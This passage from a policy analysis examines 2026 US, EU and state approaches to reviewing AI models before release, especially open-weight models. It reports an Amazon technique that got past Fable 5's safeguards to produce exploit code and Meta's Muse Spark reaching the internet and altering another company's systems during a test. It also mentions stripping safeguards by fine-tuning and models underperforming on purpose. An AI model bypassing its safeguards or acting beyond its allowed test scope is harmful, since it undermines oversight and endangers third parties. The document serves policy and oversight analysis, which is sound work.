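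The delay is useful to a regulator, though. Today's hosted models show which dangerous abilities open models are likely to have in about half a year, so an agency has time to write the tests before it needs them.

### A minimum data set for a notice

The gpt-oss file and the government evaluations indicate what an agency could reasonably require. In the table, "Yes" means a competent developer or agency could produce the item now, even if few do.

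| What the notice should contain | Available today? |
|---|---|
| A digital fingerprint of the exact file the developer will publish, with its size and the hardware needed to run it | Yes |
| Results for the published version on standard biology and cyber tests, with expert scores | Yes |
| Results for a worst-case version that the developer has altered as a skilled attacker would, with the assumed budget | Yes, for well-funded developers; OpenAI did it in 2025 |
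| Thresholds that the developer filed before it ran the tests | Yes |
| The same tests run with web search and common software tools | Yes |
| A comparison with a fixed reference model and with the best open models | Yes for published versions; no for worst-case versions of rival models |
| A description of any data the developer filtered out, with a measurement of the effect | Yes, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with its full data recipe |
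| A repeat of the main tests by a government laboratory with access to the weights | Yes for the published version; no for the worst-case version at any scale |
| Proof that the model did not underperform on purpose | No; readable reasoning gives only partial evidence |
| A reliable measure of how long safeguards will withstand tampering | No |
| An estimate of what the model will be able to do with tools that do not exist yet | No |

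The first item matters because an agency needs to know that it is reviewing the file people will download. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, so some of their numbers differ from those in the model card.

The worst-case test is the expensive part, and requiring it for every release would stop university groups and small companies from publishing models that could not help anyone build a weapon. Europe's chemicals law handles a similar problem by requiring more data as tonnage rises. For model weights, the agency could use scores on the standard tests instead of download counts, since it must decide before there are any downloads. A model that scores far below the best open models would need only a short notice, and one that scores near or above them would need the worst-case test.

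An agency should also not hold the last three rows against a developer, because nobody can fill them. If such gaps blocked a release, the rule would amount to a ban on publishing weights, which Congress should have to vote for openly. Larkspur, by contrast, could have run the worst-case test on its model before it filed the notice, so the agency would have good reason to refuse to start the 90 days until the company ran the test.

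## The American government's model reviews in 2026 and the exemption for open weights

No federal law requires an American developer to send the government a safety file before publishing a model's weights. The closest equivalent is a voluntary review that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, and open-weight models are apparently exempt from it. In the five weeks after the order, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its newest one. They did not use the new review in either case.

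### Executive Order 14409

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a hosted model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials then argued for weeks about how restrictive and compulsory a government review should be. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, and lobbying cut that to 30.

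The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests for cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public release may be later still.

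Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. The clause limits only the powers that section 3 creates, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

On paper this is weaker than a notify-and-object regime, because developers need not give notice and the order gives the government no way to object. If the 30 days pass without a reply, the developer can release the model, just as it could have without taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities. The most worrying results in OpenAI's worst-case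 tests of gpt-oss were in biology, which would not make a model "covered" under this order.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had used, including separate filter programs that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

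On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass carried almost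 no marginal risk. The government's interest in the question differs from Anthropic's, but its letter contained no evidence against the company's account.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and to their safeguards.

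The shutdown hurt some of those it was meant to protect, including the NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation, section 744.22, that lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China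 and Russia.

The most obvious objection is that the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

A deeper objection is that nothing may have been exported. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users send requests and get answers but never see the weights or source code. Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

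The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the export rules already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export of this kind, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

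Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. The government lifted the controls a week later, so it got what it wanted from Anthropic without having to win in court.

Most of these objections would no longer apply if the company were about to publish weights. *Harvard Law Review* notes that access to the weights probably is a release of technology. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public. A letter about an open-weight model would therefore have to reach the developer before publication, because afterwards the law would probably no longer apply and the copies could not be recalled. The government also has no standing rule on weights. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

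### Why an objection after release worked

The Commerce Department objected three days after the launch, but the objection still took effect within hours because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted models. Every user depended on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the department only had to send one letter to one company.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the same letter could have stopped only Anthropic from distributing more copies. People had reposted Microsoft's WizardLM 2 within hours, and Fable 5 attracted far more attention, so three days would have been ample time for others to repost it. The new filter would not have helped either, because it runs as a separate program and anyone with the weights could leave it out. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so anyone who downloaded it and removed those safeguards would have had roughly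 the model that Anthropic was trying to restrict to a small group of defenders.

The episode also shows why a government should not rely on pre-release testing alone. Government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's researchers still found something new within days. A developer can repair a hosted model after a late discovery, but when weights are published, the review before release is the last one that can lead to changes.

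Hosting also made the government's own mistakes easier to undo. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was trivial, officials cut users off from a valuable product for no good reason, but they could restore access 18 days later. The FDA can lift a hold on a clinical trial just as easily, but it needs grounds set out in law to impose one, and even the old chemicals law gave a company time to object before an EPA order took effect. Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening that took effect immediately. The company said that it supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that this action did not follow such a process.

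### GPT-5.6 and the charge of de facto licensing

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

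On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. It called the arrangement a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after saying it had received a green light from the government, Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the weeks in between as a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials.

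No law required OpenAI to wait, but the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably guess that refusing to wait might bring a similar response. It waited for a favourable decision, as a company would under an approval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the system de facto licensing.

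Conner says the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that officials can impose them without published standards and that outsiders could not tell if officials abused the power. He gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic one. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models when it sent the June letter, and without published criteria, the company's defenders and the government's cannot settle whether that dispute influenced the decision.

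Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for details it had not provided: the standards, the legal authority, the deadlines for decisions, and the process by which a company could submit evidence or appeal. They also argued that unpredictable controls push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can switch off (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Hugging Face had already used one in July, when American hosted models refused to help it analyse an attack.

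The government's review of GPT-5.6 was faster than some reviews under older systems. OpenAI waited 13 days between the model's limited and public launches, while a company that files a notice for a new chemical may wait more than a year. But the EPA receives about 200 such notices a year, and the cabinet secretaries who dealt with GPT-5.6 were handling one product. Nothing in the arrangement would require them to answer as quickly if they had 20 models to review or disliked the company.

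### The August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August and showed it to selected companies on 4 August. It did not publish the text, so this account relies on people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework can cover only closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

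Companies are to submit models that are as close to launch as possible. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access. A mix of officials carries out the review, and no single agency is in charge.

| | Voluntary framework, as reported | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the review | A developer submits a closed model | Amazon's report of a bypass | Officials' view of the model's abilities |
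| When officials act | Up to 30 days before release | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Legal basis | Executive order | Export-control law | A request from the White House |
| If officials do not reply | Developer may go ahead | Models stay off | OpenAI waited |
| Outcome | Not public | Back after 18 days, with a new filter | Public launch 13 days after the limited one |

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The text was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

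Press accounts differ slightly on how far the exemption goes. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says it covers open-weight models made by American companies. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of American press reports, adds that an exempt model might have to undergo review later if its abilities jump. That review would come too late if the developer had already published the model.

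The order does not exempt open weights, so the administration added the exemption while writing the framework. The exemption may be hard to apply because every model is closed until somebody publishes its weights, and a company can offer a hosted version first and release the weights months later. Unless the secret text addresses this, a model's exemption depends on whether its developer says it intends to release the weights.

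### The case for exempting open weights

The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests the main reason is competition with China. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was "extremely interested" in building up American open-source models and wanted the whole world to prefer them. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and people who want to run a model on their own machines will use those if American companies publish nothing comparable. A review that delays or discourages American releases would therefore barely change the world's supply of dangerous models but reduce the American share.

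The framework could not have covered Chinese models in any case, because it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the American government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's or Alibaba's models. The administration has considered other measures for these models, including trade restrictions on the companies, an official warning against using the models, and a rule that American firms could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

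Critics of the exemption doubt that it helps American developers much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expects the exemption to give Chinese companies a boost. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some American companies that publish weights fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and do not know whether they could submit a model for review if they wanted to.

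Tech Brew also suggests that open weights are exempt because a safety review would be pointless when anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards. This is a good argument against testing only the safeguards, as officials largely did with Fable 5, but reviewers could still usefully test what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The order's classified benchmark is meant to measure abilities, which are the same before and after an open-weight model's release.

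The government tests open models only after they are public. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took about three weeks, so a similar one would fit into the 30 days that the order allows before a release, but a worst-case test with extra training might not.

The exemption looks strangest beside the EPA's rules for engineered microbes, which are lighter for microbes kept in closed tanks. The White House has done the reverse for AI by exempting open-weight models, which nobody can switch off after release, while reviewing models that a company could still switch off.

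### MacCarthy's argument

In August, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the fullest case against the exemption in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He rejects a ban on open models but argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not they plan to publish it.

MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing firm had misconfigured the test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, four weeks after it began selling the model as a hosted service. Meta also planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the framework as reported, the government could review a hosted version 1.1, if Meta offered it and officials considered it state-of-the-art, but not version 1.2.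 MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from the same tests because Meta plans to publish its weights.

He answers the point about removable safeguards by noting that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. This is the weakest part of his case. Distillation takes many requests, which the host can notice and block, and it usually yields a less capable model. The host also decides who may fine-tune its model and can check the result. A better answer is that reviewers should test the model without its safeguards.

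MacCarthy argues that an American ban could reach most users of open models, because they get them through sites such as Hugging Face or run them on cloud services such as Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. He expects banned models to survive underground, as stolen credit cards do, but thinks ordinary companies would avoid them. For models and hosts abroad, he wants cooperation with China, and he thinks the United States would have more leverage if it required every developer to meet its safety requirements to sell or distribute models in the country.

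He is probably right about models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few people can run without a commercial data centre. A ban would do much less against a model that fits on one graphics processor, and almost nothing against a foreign intelligence service, which needs neither Hugging Face nor an American cloud. It would also take effect after publication, when copies already exist.

His argument is strongest where it does not depend on the ban. Meta is a known American company with an unpublished model, so the government can ask to test that model, or require it, without tracing copies. The exemption gives this up to spare American developers a delay of at most 30 days in a programme they could decline to join. That benefit is very small if the review is as voluntary as described in the order, but much larger if the review is really a licensing system, because officials might never approve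 a release.

### The September accord and the outside auditors

The administration's later steps concern companies more than particular models. In late September, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

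The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, carries the accord forward. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027, 120 days later, to settle how the government should handle the technology. As Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), it commissioned a report on AI risks and told companies that it would not tolerate late notification of incidents. It is also building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and of ways around their safeguards. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, though some members of Congress have proposed bills that would make approval a legal requirement. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards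 body, and that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wants the task force to make the security of open-weight models a priority.

In early December the White House announced dates for the promises. By 31 December 2026 each of the six companies is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

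An auditor examining Meta's controls might well look at how the company decides to publish weights. That would be the first outside check on such decisions under any of these arrangements. But companies do not have to wait for their auditors before releasing a model, and auditors cannot stop a release. Amazon, which published the weights of Ergo two days before the White House announced the dates, has not signed the accord.

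## Bills and laws that would put a government decision before release

No federal statute requires a developer to get a government decision on safety before publishing a model's weights. Four bills in Congress would move toward such a requirement, but only one would clearly require approval.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it grew out of a 269-page discussion draft only seven weeks old. Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November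 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

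According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each of the three newest bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up tests for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would both let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

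| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Department of Energy |
| What a developer needs before release | Approval | A safety framework that it publishes and follows | Compliance with government safety standards | Participation in the testing programme |
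| Main power over a release | Refuse approval | Block a dangerous model | Block a release or order an emergency halt | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| If the government has not decided | Developer must wait | Developer may release | Developer may release | Developer may release if it is taking part |

The last row follows from the basic design of each bill, and a clause on deadlines could change any of the four entries.

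### Which releases the bills would cover

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses open weights most explicitly. It would ban the deployment of a covered model, expressly including open-source release, unless the developer complies with the Energy Department's programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The developer would have to take part in the programme's tests but would not need a good result. A developer that broke the ban for a year would owe at least $365 million, roughly the cost of training a leading model.

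Hashim and colleagues do not mention open weights in their account of the three newer bills. MONITOR would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and on an ordinary reading, releasing a model includes publishing its weights.

The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers open weights through its definitions. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which includes offering weights for download. It also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that launched a hosted model and published its weights months later might therefore have to assess it again. By contrast, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly exempts open models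 from review.

The definition of "deploy" leaves out sharing a model with a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, and it doesn't say how the recipient must protect the weights. A developer could therefore send its weights to any number of outside testers without deploying the model. Richardson-Merrell used a similar gap to distribute thalidomide.

The size threshold is a bigger limit, since the July text applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and later modifications. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so the total cannot have been much more than 1.5 × 10^25, less than a sixth of the threshold. The bill would therefore not have covered gpt-oss-120b, the only American open-weight release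 whose developer is known to have built and tested a worst-case version.

Most of the duties also depend on the developer's revenue and spending. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, faces assessment by a licensed verification organisation. The regulator could raise all of these thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers will need less computing to reach any given level of ability, and a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the thresholds.

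### What a reviewer would have to find

The July FRONTIER text defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the value of open weights to researchers and small companies would count in favour of a release. The EPA may not weigh costs in this way when it judges a new chemical.

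The bill addresses marginal risk in two passages that don't fit together well. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so Larkspur could argue that anyone can already get the same help from Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the bill separately excludes public information only if people can find it somewhere other than in a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose AI model. Read together, the passages probably mean that a textbook counts as public and another model does not. That reading would stop developers from citing one another's models as predicates, as the makers of hip implants did with their devices, and would set a much stricter baseline than OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

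FRONTIER leaves most of the judgement to private parties. Developers choose their own risk thresholds and decide whether to release. The government licenses the verification organisations instead of the models, and it can revoke a licence if models an organisation verified turn out to lack adequate protection. The organisation keeps its licence if it had reported the weakness and the developer ignored its advice, so it has a strong reason to write down its doubts. Trahan's November revision also covers the danger of AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

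The SAFE AI Act would give the government much better evidence because its evaluators would test models inside the companies, before a company used a model internally or released it. The evaluators could examine a model before the developer added safeguards, and possibly use the developer's computers for the worst-case test that a government laboratory cannot afford.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department test models with attacks at least as strong as those it expects. For published weights, the obvious attack is fine-tuning, so a faithful reading of the bill would require testing a worst-case fine-tuned version like the one OpenAI built. The department would give developers formal reports on the risks it found.

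It is less clear how the newer bills treat missing evidence. Hashim and colleagues describe no missing-data rule in any of them. MONITOR will work like the FDA's drug law only if the regulator must refuse submissions that contain too little evidence to judge. FRONTIER looks closer to the 1976 chemicals law. The July text defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is present or impending, and officials who must show such a risk cannot do so by pointing out that a test was never run. Denison described the same circular problem at the EPA.

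### A missed deadline

Hashim and colleagues call MONITOR a "full-on licensing regime" that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They do not report how long the regulator would have to decide, or what would happen if it missed the deadline. A clause that automatically approved applications after a set number of days would turn MONITOR into a notify-and-object regime, like the EPA's low-volume exemption before 2025.

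OpenAI has proposed such a rule in its blueprint for federal legislation, which would let a developer release a model if the government's evaluator missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the blueprint, objects that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute also argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. That argument favours SAFE's evaluators over the verification organisations in MONITOR and FRONTIER, at least while a review covers only a few companies.

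Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment. Open models trail the best hosted ones by roughly three to eight months, so abilities that only hosted models have when the law passes would probably be available to download long before the standards applied.

The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes it as authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". That wording suits a hosted model much better than weights. Before publication, Larkspur can say that a file on its own servers endangers nobody. After publication, the danger may well be immediate, but an order can reach only Larkspur, not the people who already have copies. The bill could avoid this by stating that a planned publication counts as an immediate danger if the model would be dangerous once people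 had copies.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and says it would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Europe's notice and recall

The European Union's AI Act requires notice but no waiting period. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The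 Act exempts open-weight models from some of its paperwork unless they have systemic risk.

These rules don't make the developer wait for a reply. If Larkspur's model met the test and Larkspur had done the required work, it could notify the Commission and publish the weights the same day. A lack of reply would have no legal effect because the Commission has no decision to make at that point.

The Commission's power applies after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part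 of the law.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models, but its definitions show what recall could mean for weights. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, and recall means getting the product back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer of open weights can withdraw its model by deleting its page and asking sites such as Hugging Face to remove copies. To recall the model, it can only warn the users it knows about and publish a safer version.

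Such an order would still have some effect, because European companies that had built products on the model would probably replace it, and cloud providers might stop offering it. The threat of a fine could also make developers more careful before they publish. But the Commission might struggle to justify fining a company that had done everything it could to obey.

The European rules are also weak on modified copies. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a person who alters a model takes on a provider's duties for the altered version only if the alteration used more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals of harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so nobody takes on a provider's duties for the version most likely to cause harm.

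### Disclosure in the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Frontier developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

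None of these laws requires a developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model. They give regulators information and let them hold a company to its published framework. Incident reports are much less useful for open weights because a developer usually won't know what other people do with their copies.

California may go further. Hashim and colleagues reported that in November 2026 the state released proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Monitors could see a model before its release, but an emergency shutdown would have the same weakness as a European recall.

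### Would approval end open-weight publishing?

More than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter in the summer of 2026 defending open weights. They asked policymakers to address genuine risks with targeted measures and avoid sweeping restrictions. Masnick (2026) reports that the letter responded to talk in the Trump administration of banning or limiting open models. OpenAI and Google signed some days after it came out. Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban.

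*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) objects that policy proposals often assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards, which isn't how open-source development works. A regulator would in effect ban publishing weights if it made approval conditional on developers keeping control of a model or proving that its safeguards will survive fine-tuning.

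Liability could keep developers from releasing weights even if the government never refused a release. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A developer that published weights might have to pay for the behaviour of a copy that a stranger had retrained, though Hashim and colleagues don't say whether SAFE's liability would extend to modified copies. FRONTIER's July text excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, but it leaves retrained copies in doubt because retraining changes the model itself.

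California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have kept the original developer responsible for modified copies unless somebody had retrained the model on a very large scale, at a cost of more than $10 million. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down the copies under their own control, but no others. That shutdown rule is compatible with open weights. The rule on modified copies would have left Larkspur responsible for a cheap fine-tune that removed its model's refusals. That is harsh if Larkspur could not have foreseen the harm, but much less so if a worst-case test would have revealed it.

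The sponsors' published replies mostly concern size. FRONTIER ties coverage to spending on AI so that smaller innovators can build new technologies without "unnecessary federal red tape", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office. This protects universities and small companies that publish weights, but not Amazon or Meta. In support of SAFE, Maloy says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself. Those are good reasons for a review, but they don't show how an open model could pass one.

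The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues for a legal safe harbour for open weights, partly because Chinese laboratories have become the global default for such models. The Institute for Security and Technology opposes safe harbours in general, because a developer faces consequences for neglecting its other obligations only if it is liable for severe harms. The two positions can be reconciled if the protection depends on evidence. A developer that ran a worst-case test, reported it honestly and received approval could be shielded from claims about the risks it disclosed, but not from claims about those it hid.

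Requiring approval would not necessarily end open-weight publishing. Amazon's Ergo would probably have passed a comparison with the models already available. The requirement would threaten releases that made clearly more dangerous abilities publicly available. It would also threaten all other releases if the bill's standard required control after publication or if the regulator took a year to decide.

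### Weights published in other countries

A national approval requirement can apply to foreign developers on paper. FRONTIER covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses similar wording for deployment. Moonshot AI, which sells access to its Kimi models, would probably fall under both if its models were large enough. The EU requires a foreign developer of a systemic-risk model to appoint a representative in Europe, so that regulators have someone to contact.

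Enforcement is harder. An American regulator can fine a company that has money or customers in the United States and threaten to cut it off from them. If Moonshot valued its freedom to publish more than its American business, it could put the weights on a Chinese site for anyone to download. An order to American hosting sites would then deter ordinary businesses but not a determined attacker.

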